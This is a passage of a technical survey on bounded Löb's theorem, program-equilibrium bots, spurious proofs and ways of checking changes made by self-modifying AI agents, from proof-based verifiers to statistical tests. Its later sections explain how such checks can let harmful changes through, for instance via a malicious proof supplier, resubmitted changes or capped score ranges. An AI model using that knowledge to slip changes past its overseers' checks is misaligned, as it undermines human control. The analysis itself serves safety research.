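6. By step 1, this implication is equivalent to ψ(k), so S has proved ψ(k) for all large k. For a particular k, the proof of ψ(k) has a length of order log k, and g(k) must exceed that length.
7. S can prove that such a proof exists, so it proves □_{g(k)} ψ(k). Step 5 then gives p(k).

For example, suppose f(k) = k, checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes ℓ² symbols, and k is 10¹². Then g(k) can be 10⁴ and h(k) can be 10⁹. Checking takes 10⁸ symbols, which is less than h(k), and the sum in step 4 is about 10⁹, far below the cutoff. Since k has 40 binary digits, step 6 can use up to 250 symbols per digit.

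The theorem can fail if the cutoff does not grow. If f(k) is always 0, assumption 7 holds for every statement because no proof has 0 symbols, so the theorem would imply that every statement is provable.

### Why two copies of DupocBot cooperate

Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with cutoff k cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find one and cooperate, so p(k) is true. S can prove this implication from the code for all k at once, which gives assumption 7 with f(k) = k. The theorem then implies that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k, so both programs find one and cooperate.

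This argument avoids the regress because it uses only the fact that any proof within k would make both programs cooperate, without tracing one search into the other. Two programs that instead ran each other's code would never finish unless they sometimes acted without running it.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, compares DupocBot with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text and so would defect against the same program with different formatting. DupocBot's choice depends on what its opponent does, and it never cooperates with a defector, because a sound system has no proof that a defector cooperates.

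The theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and readers of *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, often expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot. But when CupodBot plays a copy of itself, the self-fulfilling statement is "both defect". If this statement has a proof within k, both programs find the proof and defect, so by the theorem two CupodBots defect when k is large.

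### The repaired argument and the unknown threshold

Levine reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine says that the theorem requires "internal domination", which seems to mean that f(k) must outgrow the resources needed to write and check proofs, and that S must be able to prove that it does. S must be able to prove this because steps 3, 4 and 6 use these inequalities inside S.

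An example, which does not come from Levine, shows that the theorem fails without this requirement. Let p(k) be the bounded consistency statement Con(k), and let f(k) be k if Con(k) holds and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so it grows fast enough. S can also prove □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, because if Con(k) holds, p(k) is true, and if it fails, f(k) is 0 and no proof is short enough. The theorem would then imply that S proves Con(k) for all large k, and therefore its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The example does not satisfy the corrected hypothesis because S cannot prove that f(k) keeps growing.

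The "repaired cooperation argument" in Levine's survey is most likely the argument for cooperation based on the corrected theorem. The repair does not change the outcome for two copies of DupocBot, because their cutoff is k itself and S can easily prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. Critch had also used the theorem to argue that programs with different code and different cutoffs cooperate, so the gap affected that argument too.

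Nobody has calculated how large k must be. Earlier work assumed that the work of checking, E(ℓ), grows in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem. In a rough calculation, the threshold would be about 3 × 10³² if the only condition were k > (log k)¹⁶, and about 1,000 if it were k > 100 · log k. Neither number is an estimate of the real threshold, because both leave out most of the constants and the true amount of checking may be far below the proven bound.

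Levine therefore asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require if S proves □P → P in k symbols, where □ sets no limit on proof length. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let designers choose a cutoff. He suggests first running a bounded proof search in a weak system for pairs of simple programs, recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate, and seeing how that limit grows with the length of their code.

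### A formal proof system for the games

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised them in Lean. More than half of the code, 96,000 lines, proves assumption 5, that S can check its own proofs with bounded resources. Their version of bounded Löb's theorem uses f(k) = k and no longer assumes that the proof system is efficient.

Their result for DupocBot against CupodBot, described earlier, confirms a conjecture by Critch, Dennis and Russell. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* explains why the symmetry between the two programs was not enough to prove it. Exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the procedure that checks proofs, so one program's search might succeed while the other's fails.

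Duclaux and colleagues built the symmetry into the proof system. Under its axiom about the actions, one of the symbols for C and D stands for 0 and the other for 1, but the axiom does not specify which. If the axiom had fixed C as 0, exchanging the symbols would have turned it into a false statement.

S represents programs as numbers, which don't change when C and D are exchanged, so a sentence about DupocBot would not become one about CupodBot. The researchers solved this by giving programs names that contain both action symbols. The names of DupocBot and CupodBot use the same number and differ only in the order of the two symbols. Exchanging the symbols then turns each proof about one program into a proof of the same length about the other.

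With this symmetry, the argument from an earlier section applies, so the result holds for every k. It may not hold for a proof system that treats the actions differently.

### When a certificate of failure decides the outcome

The twelve programs in the main outcome table form 78 pairings, including each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them. The other nine depend on whether a proof that a search has failed fits within the cutoff.

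CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof within k that its opponent is literally CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot, the statement is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates at every k.

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Such a proof must show that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same cutoff k, finds nothing. If a proof this short exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. Proving that one exists would settle the bounded consistency problem, which is described in the section on proof length and is still open.

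Bounded Löb's theorem doesn't help here because the statement that CupodTrollBot cooperates is not self-fulfilling. CupodTrollBot cooperates because its own search fails, whatever DupocBot finds, so a proof that it cooperates would not make it cooperate.

The difficulty comes from the way CupodTrollBot is written. If it compared its opponent's text directly with CupodBot's, it would make the same choices, but a record of the comparison would be a short proof that it cooperates with DupocBot, and for large k both programs would cooperate. Raising only DupocBot's cutoff should also help. By Pudlák's upper bound, a certificate of failure has length polynomial in k, so DupocBot should find it if its cutoff is a high enough power of k.

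### A program that defects against everyone

Another program from the 2022 paper, DIMCID, searches for a proof within k that "if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects". If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* gave as an example that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong and that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program:

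1. Suppose S has a proof, slightly shorter than k symbols, that DIMCID defects.
2. An implication with a false premise is true. A few more symbols therefore give a proof within k that "if DIMCID cooperates, then its opponent defects".
3. DIMCID finds a proof of this implication and defects.
4. The statement "DIMCID defects" is therefore self-fulfilling, and by bounded Löb's theorem S proves it for large k.

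The argument does not depend on the opponent. DIMCID defects against a harmless program because of the true but useless statement that the program would defect if DIMCID did something DIMCID will not do.

### Spurious proofs

The same thing can happen to a program with no opponent. Suppose a program can choose between option 1, which yields 5, and option 2, which yields 10. As a precaution, it first searches for a proof within k that "if the program takes option 2, it receives 0". If it finds one, it takes option 1, and otherwise it takes option 2.

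With a small cutoff, the search fails and the program receives 10. With a large cutoff, the argument for DIMCID applies. A proof that the program takes option 1 leads to a proof of the warning about option 2, which makes the program take option 1. By bounded Löb's theorem, both proofs exist within a large enough k, so the program receives only 5, even though the proof system is sound and every step is valid.

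A proof of this kind is called spurious. It establishes "if the program does A, the result is bad" only because the program will not do A, and formal logic counts an implication as true whenever its premise is false. In ordinary speech, "if the program takes option 2" is about what would happen if it did, so nobody would say that option 2 yields 0.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) discusses the problem in a model that Vladimir Slepnev proposed in 2011. The model formalizes updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent evaluates its choice as the output of its own code. A program A acts in a completely known, deterministic world U and uses a system such as Peano arithmetic to look for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes action a, then U yields u".

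### Which proof comes first

The order of the search can decide which option the program takes. Suppose the program stops at the first proof it finds of either of these two statements:

- **Genuine:** option 1 pays 5 and option 2 pays 10.
- **Spurious:** option 1 pays 5 and option 2 pays 0.

Both statements mean "if the program takes the option, it receives this amount". If the spurious proof comes first, the program takes option 1 and the spurious statement is true. If the genuine proof comes first, the program takes option 2 and receives 10. This makes the spurious statement false, so a sound system cannot prove it. A spurious proof can therefore exist only if it comes before the genuine one. The cautious program above was vulnerable because it first searched for a proof that option 2 had a bad outcome.

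An outside supplier can also control the order in which an agent sees proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev considers an agent that receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do on its own. A malicious searcher goes through all proofs until it finds a spurious one, then hands it to the agent. If a spurious proof exists, the searcher finds it, the agent follows it, and the spurious statement becomes true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof does exist.

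*Pitfalls with proofs* describes a similar self-reference, in which the statement to be proved is that an agent takes a certain action when shown that very proof.

Slepnev's searcher needs exponential time because it tries every proof in order. In *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*, he asks whether a searcher could construct the self-referential proof quickly and directly. The argument above relies on the searcher finding any spurious proof that exists, so it does not apply to the obvious shortcut, a program that prints one particular proof.

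### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to examine every proof within the cutoff k and take the option with the highest proved reward. Because the program takes that option, it receives the proved reward if S is sound. In the example, it receives 10 once k is large enough to include the genuine proof about option 2. If that proof is too long, the program may receive only 5 because of an ordinary timeout. However, the program must finish the whole search before it acts.

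Another remedy, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe", has the program begin by searching, up to a cutoff K, for a proof that it will not take some option. If it finds one, it immediately takes that option. A sound system cannot have such a proof within the cutoff, because the program would make the proof's conclusion false.

This also prevents the main search from finding spurious proofs. Suppose S proved in j symbols that option 2 yields 0. The world's code gives a short proof that option 2 yields 10, and the two proofs together show that the program does not take option 2. If the extra reasoning takes s symbols, the combined proof has j + s symbols, so j + s must exceed K. If the main search has a cutoff of at most K − s, it never finds a spurious proof of this kind.

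The guarantee requires the first search to have a larger cutoff than the main one. It also depends heavily on soundness. If one axiom is false, the program might prove that it will not take a dangerous action and then take that action because of the proof.

A third proposal uses proof length to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is the real consequence of A. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves, at any length, that action 1 yields 10.

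Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 should pay 10. But Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. If the agent takes action 1, then Peano arithmetic has a proof that action 1 pays 10.
2. It can also prove that the agent takes action 1, by recording the successful search.
3. It therefore proves that the reward is 10, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

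"If the agent takes action 1, it receives 0" is therefore a theorem, while the intuitively correct statement, "If the agent takes action 1, it receives 10", has no proof of any length. Comparing proof lengths selects the wrong answer. Choosing the highest proved reward also fails here, because the statement with the higher reward can't be proved.

### Judging changes to the program itself

The same danger arises when a self-modifying program evaluates what would happen if it accepted a change. The table applies the arguments above to three verifiers with a cutoff k. In the first two, the sentence depends on the verifier's own decision.

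| Sentence the verifier tries to prove | If it finds a proof | If it does not | Result for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the verifier accepts the change, harm follows | Reject | Accept | It rejects every change |
| If it accepts, the reward is 5; if it keeps the old code, the reward is 0 | Accept | Keep the old code | It can accept a change even if the old code would earn 10 |
| The successor never performs a forbidden operation | Accept | Keep the old code | The decision does not make the sentence true |

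The first verifier behaves like DIMCID, so the guarantee from an earlier section is limited. A verifier that accepts by default is guaranteed never to reject a good change only when the refutation is about the successor itself, not about what follows from accepting it.

The second result is more serious because keeping the old code after a timeout does not prevent it. Suppose S can prove that accepting the change leads to a reward of 5. If the verifier proves the whole sentence, it accepts the change, and the claim about keeping the old code is then true because its premise is false. The sentence is self-fulfilling, so for large k the verifier finds a proof and replaces a program that would earn 10 with one that earns 5.

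Designers can avoid both errors by comparing the two programs directly. The score J from the first section depends only on a program's code, so J(q) > J(p) means the same whether or not the verifier accepts q. The Gödel machine's target theorem also avoids a false premise, because both utilities it compares are defined whatever value the switchbit takes. But setting one bit leaves the rest of the world unchanged, including any prediction another program has already made of the machine's choice. When such a prediction exists, the comparison can miss part of what the choice would reveal or affect.

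Cutoffs also don't solve a problem from the previous section, where a program counts as good if it presses a button or hands over to a provably good successor. Suppose the proof must have at most k symbols, and a program with cutoff k always hands over to an exact copy of itself. If there is a proof within k symbols that the program is good, then its successor is provably good, which makes the program good. By bounded Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists for large k, so every copy counts as good even though none ever presses the button.

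Self-fulfilling proofs can help when two programs have to change together. For example, each might switch to a new communication protocol only after proving that the other will switch too. They are in the same position as two DupocBots, so for large k both can switch without an infinite regress.

The theorem does not help a program trust a successor's proofs, so the Löbian obstacle remains. S can prove assumption 7 because DupocBot's code guarantees that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. But a proof that a successor never overflows its memory does not change the successor.

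## Time limits in working verifiers and self-modifying agents

Engineers run proof searches with a time limit every day. In Dafny, Verus and F\*, which are tools for writing verified software, a programmer states what a piece of code must do, and an automatic solver, usually Microsoft's Z3, looks for a proof that it does. Language models now write proofs too. Some AI agents rewrite their own code, but they accept the changes on weaker evidence than proof.

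### How program verifiers limit the solver

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes an upper bound for a list of numbers. The programmer supplies the invariant that, at the start of each round of the loop, the current bound is at least as large as every number seen so far. Verus turns this into three claims: the invariant holds at the start, each round preserves it, and at the end it implies that the result is an upper bound. For each claim, Verus sends the solver a query containing its negation. If the solver shows that the negation cannot be true, it has proved the claim.

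The search may never end, because the query contains general statements that have infinitely many instances, such as one about every position in the list. Verus also adds general facts about vectors and other standard constructs, so the query for the second claim is about 6,000 lines long. The solver has to choose which instances to use, and each one can introduce expressions that lead to more instances. A verifier therefore stops the solver at a cutoff if it hasn't finished, and treats the claim as unproved.

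A cutoff in seconds makes a verifier's answer depend on the machine. Suppose a proof takes 30 million solver operations and the limit is 20 seconds. A computer that performs two million operations per second finds the proof in 15 seconds and accepts the program. One that performs one million per second would need 30 seconds, so it times out. A single computer can also accept the program one day and time out on another, because other programs compete for its processor.

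Z3 therefore counts its own operations, and Dafny can stop it at a chosen count instead of a chosen time. With a limit of 40 million units, both computers in the example accept the program. For the same query, solver version and settings, the count does not depend on the machine's speed, but a new solver version can change it. The count also doesn't convert exactly into seconds, so a program that must answer by a deadline needs a clock as well.

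A self-modifying program has another reason to count operations. It may have to prove what its own verifier will decide, and it cannot derive how busy the processor will be from axioms about its code.

### What a longer limit achieves

Shah and colleagues built a new solver, Sundance, and compared it with three others on 4,086 Verus queries that they had not used during development.

| Solver | Solved within 10 seconds | Solved within 60 seconds |
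|---|---|---|
| Sundance | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| cvc5 | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Z3, recording its proofs | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Alt-Ergo | 77.4% | 82.8% |

Raising the time limit sixfold adds 15 percentage points for Z3 but only about four or five for the other solvers, so the ranking depends on the limit. At 60 seconds, Sundance is close to the most it can solve, because it supports the features of only 91.3% of these queries. The queries also favour Z3 because they come from projects that programmers had already verified with it. Z3 solves nearly all of them when it doesn't record proofs.

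More time often doesn't help when a proof needs an idea the solver cannot supply. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a tool that certifies how strong the specifications of Dafny methods are. Its automatic proofs failed for 72 methods after a median of 3.7 seconds, so a larger time limit probably wouldn't have helped. All 72 could be proved with additional annotations, which had a median length of 32 lines. For 59 of them, the annotations included a lemma proved by induction.

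A timeout alone doesn't show why verification failed. According to *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), the statement may be false, an invariant may be too weak, a necessary fact may be missing, or the solver may have too much context to handle. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that programmers often can't tell which part of the program needs more work, and recommends breaking the proof into parts and checking each separately.

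Splitting a proof can also greatly reduce the computation needed to check it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* reports a proof about the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of mutually connected points in a network. Checking its assertions together took 113.2 million resource units, while checking them separately took 5.2 million. With a cutoff of 50 million units, Dafny would reject the first version and accept the second. Reorganisation is not always enough, though. In a proof about another graph algorithm, 36 timeouts remained after the researchers hid some details from the solver.

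### Harmless edits that cause timeouts

Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions does not change a query's meaning, but it can change the order in which the solver tries its options. The solver may then take far longer and time out on a statement it previously proved. Researchers call this proof instability.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) tested how a solver responds to equivalent versions of the same query, using six projects written in three verification languages. They generated more than three million versions from 17,043 queries, which took about 578 days of processor time.

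Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 rearranged queries, changing only the order of the assertions. Each run had a limit of 20 minutes. They used two definitions of instability:

- If the solver finished every version of a query, the query was unstable when the standard deviation of the running times was at least as large as their mean.
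- If some versions timed out, the query was unstable when the solver succeeded on between 5% and 95% of the versions.

In both cases, a query counted as unstable only with statistical confidence. The highest rate of instability was 29%, for Z3 on difficult queries from bounded model checking, meaning those whose original version had timed out on at least one of two solvers. The other combinations of solver and query set had rates between 0% and 14%. None of the queries came from Dafny or Verus, so these rates may not apply to them.

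A long time limit can hide instability. Z3 solved about 95% of the randomly chosen model-checking queries within 20 minutes, but the standard deviation of its running times was 22% of the mean. With a shorter limit, some of the slower versions would have timed out. Evans and colleagues also found that queries with longer average running times tended to vary more, even relative to that average, so the queries closest to the cutoff are likely to be the least predictable.

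Much of the problem comes from facts that a proof does not need. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) attributed 78% of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to irrelevant context and presented a filter to remove it. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) ran the Mariposa tool on four Verus projects. Most became slightly less stable when the solver had more facts, but one became more stable.

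Another approach is to rewrite equivalent queries into one standard form before solving them, as *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes. Finding a perfect standard form is itself hard, so the method works in most cases but not all. Zhou, Shah and colleagues, in *Cazamariposas* (2025), instead diagnose and repair individual proofs after they fail. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suspect that the instability often comes from engineering problems in the solvers that developers could fix. The undecidability theorems don't contradict this, because an unstable query has a proof that the solver finds in some orders.

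If a self-modifying program keeps its old code after a timeout, instability makes it miss improvements but does not make it accept unsound changes. The program can also retry a query in a different order. If the solver succeeds on 40% of the orders, five random attempts have about a 92% chance of finding a proof.

### Proofs written by language models

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) measured how success rises with the search budget. For each of 423 formal specifications, the models had to write a program and a Lean proof that the program met the specification. The tasks covered arithmetic on very large numbers (62), memory safety and correctness (172), and data structures, algorithms and mathematics (189). Each task had a limit of 50 model calls and no fixed time limit.

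OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 22.5% of these tasks in the benchmark's original evaluation in 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with five attempts per task and no intermediate reasoning. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% with ten calls per task. The way it used its budget therefore mattered more than the change of model.

Yao also tested a tree search. A parent agent chooses a direction for the proof, a subagent works on it for up to ten calls, and the parent then either lets that subagent continue or starts another in a new direction. The table compares this with a single agent that works without interruption. Both use GPT-5.4.

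| Calls allowed | Single agent, all tasks | Tree search, all tasks | Single agent, large numbers | Tree search, large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 56.5% | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 74.5% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| 30 | 89.6% | 83.2% | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| 40 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 72.6% |

On the large-number tasks, the single agent improved slowly at first and then solved 22 of the 62 between its 20th and 30th calls. A designer who saw only the first 20 calls might have concluded that more calls would help little. Yao suggests that the agent may stay with its first strategy for many calls before it tries a better one. A larger budget did not make up for a weaker model, since GPT-5.4-mini solved 12.9% of the large-number tasks with 10 calls and only 17.7% with 50.

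Tree search did worse mainly because it interrupted the work. In an early version, which solved only 67.8% of all tasks, new subagents received the partial proof but not the record of how earlier subagents had reached it. Its first subagents made 11.5 library searches for each proof they submitted, compared with 5.3 for the single agent. Passing on the full record raised the final success rate to 88.2%. Changing direction still helped on hard tasks at small budgets, but it hurt on proofs that needed long work on one approach.

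Solutions counted only if Lean's checker accepted them, but the benchmark's creators had used language models to translate the specifications of 234 tasks into Lean, so some of the translations may not express what the specifications' writers intended.

### Lean agents that rewrite themselves

In Yao's experiments, the agents' code stayed the same. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own prompts, tools and method for finding proofs, but not the Lean checker or the code that calculated its score. The first version made one attempt at each proof. Over 15 generations, agents produced modified versions of themselves, and the researchers tested the most promising ones on 244 competition problems that had not been used to select them. Each attempt at a problem had a limit of 1,200 seconds.

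The success rate on these problems rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% for the best agent of the last generation. During this run, the researchers replaced practice problems that all agents had solved with new and often harder ones. In a comparison run with fixed practice problems, the best result was 32.0%. The comparison is biased towards the first run, because the researchers tested nine of its agents and only two from the other. They also did each run only once, so nobody knows how much of the difference was due to chance.

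The most successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. They also learned to check whether a lemma existed before citing it, since the model often invented lemma names. Other agents divided a theorem into lemmas, but the lemmas often did not fit together in the final proof, and the extra steps increased the risk of a timeout.

More attempts did not always help within the fixed time. As an agent added failed proofs and error messages to its prompt, the model's answers took longer and were sometimes incomplete. One agent that allowed 20 to 25 attempts solved only 3 of its 76 practice problems.

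The agents' changes to themselves were tested but never proved. A modified agent first had to run without crashing, and its score on the practice problems then determined how likely it was to produce further versions. Lean guaranteed that each accepted solution was a valid proof, but a new agent would not necessarily find more proofs than its predecessor. The ninth-generation agent that the researchers tested solved 11.9% of the 244 problems, fewer than the original agent.

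### Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent

Several recent systems are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but drop its proof requirement. Li and colleagues built on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which a coding agent rewrites its own code and then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of versions and chooses among them when it creates new ones.

Li and colleagues use a similar rule to choose parents. A version with score q and n children is chosen with probability proportional to q/(1 + n). A version with a score of 0.5 and four children has a weight of 0.1, while one with a score of 0.3 and no children has a weight of 0.3, so the weaker version is three times as likely to be chosen. This gives apparently worse changes a chance to lead to better ones, whereas a verifier that accepts only improvements would discard them. However, the archive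 then offers no guarantee about any particular version.

Hyperagents (2026) extends this design by combining two agents in one editable program. One agent solves tasks, and the other modifies both agents, including its own method of making changes. Gödel Agent (2025) uses a language model to rewrite its own code, including the part that makes the changes, based on feedback from tasks.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) changes its evaluators along with its agents. This is useful for tasks with no fixed correct answer, but a score may then rise because the standard changed. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the Lean checker fixed and changing only the problems.

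All these systems can adopt a change that does well on a few tasks by chance, which is the error Sun and colleagues set out to prevent.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with a statistical test that limits the probability of accepting a change that lowers the average score.

The system runs the old and new versions n times with matching random seeds and records the difference in score each time. Let m be the average difference, and suppose every difference lies between a and b. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower bound for the true average improvement:

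L = m − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The probability that the true average is below L is at most δ. The system accepts the change if L is greater than 0 and otherwise keeps the old version.

For example, suppose the differences lie between −1 and 1 and δ is 0.1. With 30 runs, the average improvement must exceed 0.39. To accept an average improvement of 0.05, the system needs about 1,840 runs. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs needed, whereas reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

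### Dividing the permitted error over many changes

If each test has an error probability of 0.1, a long series of tests is likely to let a harmful change through. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget δ for the whole series and give each test a share. The probability of accepting at least one harmful change is then at most the sum of the shares.

The simplest method divides δ equally. Their harmonic schedule gives more to early tests. For B rounds, test t receives

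δₜ = δ / (t · H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B.

With a total of 0.1 and six rounds, the shares are about 0.041, 0.020, 0.014, 0.010, 0.008 and 0.007. A variant saves the budget for promising changes by first screening each proposal with a preliminary test that takes little compute. Only the full tests that follow use up a share, so the first full test receives 0.041 even if it happens in round 4.

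This schedule requires a fixed number of rounds, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. For an endless series of tests, the shares must shrink faster, for example in proportion to 1/t². In the earlier example, the thousandth test would then need about 13,300 runs to accept an improvement of 0.05, roughly seven times as many as a single test with the whole budget. The number of runs needed to maintain the same guarantee thus rises slowly as the program keeps changing.

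Wu and colleagues also describe a test that can stop early. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the new version is better. After each run, the difference x between the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, multiplies the wealth by 1 + x. If the new version is no better, the expected wealth never rises, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the system accepts the change when the wealth reaches 10. If every run shows an improvement of 0.2, this takes 13 runs.

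The published algorithm is flawed because it carries the wealth over from one change to the next. Suppose a good change raises the wealth to 20, and the runs for a second, harmful change multiply it by 0.6. The wealth is then 12, still above 10, so the system accepts the second change even though the runs for that change are evidence against it. Restarting the wealth at 1 for each change and requiring it to reach 1/δₜ would restore the guarantee.

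### Results of the statistical test

Wu and colleagues tested changes to training settings and search settings, not to program code.

| Task | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Smaller training batches | Accepted: accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | Ten combinations of settings | One accepted: accuracy rose from 56.05% to 61.56% |
| ImageNet-100 (larger images) | Mixing training images less | Rejected: 2.9 points better in screening, 4.03 points worse in the full test |
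| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Eight combinations of settings | All rejected: average score fell from 493.4 to 447.7 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | Different starting settings | Accepted: average score rose by 513.2 |

The ImageNet-100 result shows why a second test is useful. The screening used 4 runs, and the full test used 12 longer ones. A system that relied on the screening alone would have adopted a worse version.

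The guarantee depends on the assumed range of differences. Accuracy can change by up to 100 percentage points in either direction. With that range and δ = 0.1, neither the lower bound nor the betting test would accept an improvement of 5.51 points after 30 runs, so the CIFAR-100 experiment must have assumed a much narrower range. In LunarLander, the assumed maximum was 600 points, but one run improved by 1,344.8, and the reported averages suggest that the test cut larger differences down to 600.

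Capping large differences can hide rare but serious losses. Suppose a change gains 1 point in each of 29 runs and loses 100 in the thirtieth. The true average is a loss of about 2.4 points, but if the test caps every gain or loss at 1 point, the average becomes a gain of 0.93. All the differences in the accepted LunarLander test were gains, so the cap hid no losses there.

The test also assumes that the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. It does not prevent the drift under a fixed horizon described in an earlier section.

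### Logical induction

Statistical tests suit questions that a program can answer by sampling. They are less helpful for a single mathematical statement, such as "this program never performs a forbidden operation", which is either true or false. If the proof search times out, an estimate of how likely the statement is to be true might still be useful.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns such probabilities. Levine describes it as a market in which each sentence is a stock whose price changes from day to day as a slow proof search reveals more theorems. A share pays 1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 0.9 represents a 90% belief. By definition, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profit in this market while risking only a limited amount.

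Under this condition, prices must reflect patterns before proofs are available. Suppose an efficient program lists infinitely many provable sentences, but the search takes a long time to find each proof. If the prices stayed low, a trader could buy every sentence on the list and make unlimited profit. The prices must therefore approach 1, even for sentences the search has not yet proved.

A false sentence can have a high price. If a false safety claim has a price of 0.99, a trader who sells one share earns 0.99 when the refutation appears. Because this profit is limited, the condition allows the mistake and sets no deadline for correcting it. The condition rules out endless patterns of mistakes that traders can exploit, but one bad change may be enough to remove a self-modifying program's safety checks.

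Suppose a program accepts every change whose safety claim reaches a price of 0.99 by a fixed day. It always halts with an answer, so it is a verifier in the sense of the first section and cannot be both sound and complete. A proposer could also search for changes whose safety claims have misleadingly high prices. The price of a true safety claim without a proof does not converge to 1, so requiring certainty would exclude the same programs as requiring a proof. The known method for calculating the prices is far too slow for practical use.

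### Proof, testing and statistical acceptance compared

The three ways of accepting a change fail in different ways and have different costs.

| | Proof with a cutoff | Testing to a horizon | Statistical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may go wrong | False axioms, a wrong specification or a faulty checker can let a harmful change through. | The successor can break the rule after the horizon or on an untested input. | A harmful change can pass with probability up to δ, or more if the assumptions about the runs are false. |
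| What is missed | Good changes that have no proof, or whose proof the search does not reach in time | Benefits that appear only after the horizon | Improvements too small to detect with the available runs |
| What it costs | A search that can take exponential time, although proof-carrying code moves this work to the supplier | Up to T steps for each run, multiplied by the number of inputs | A number of runs that grows with the inverse square of the improvement |

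Repeated attempts also affect proof checkers and statistical tests differently. A verifier that requires a proof can try a hundred versions of the same query without becoming less reliable, since the checker accepts only valid proofs. Rerunning a deterministic program on the same input up to the same horizon gives the same result. But repeating a statistical test until it succeeds undermines its guarantee. If a harmful change has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. If a proposer can resubmit rejected changes, all its attempts therefore have to share one error budget.
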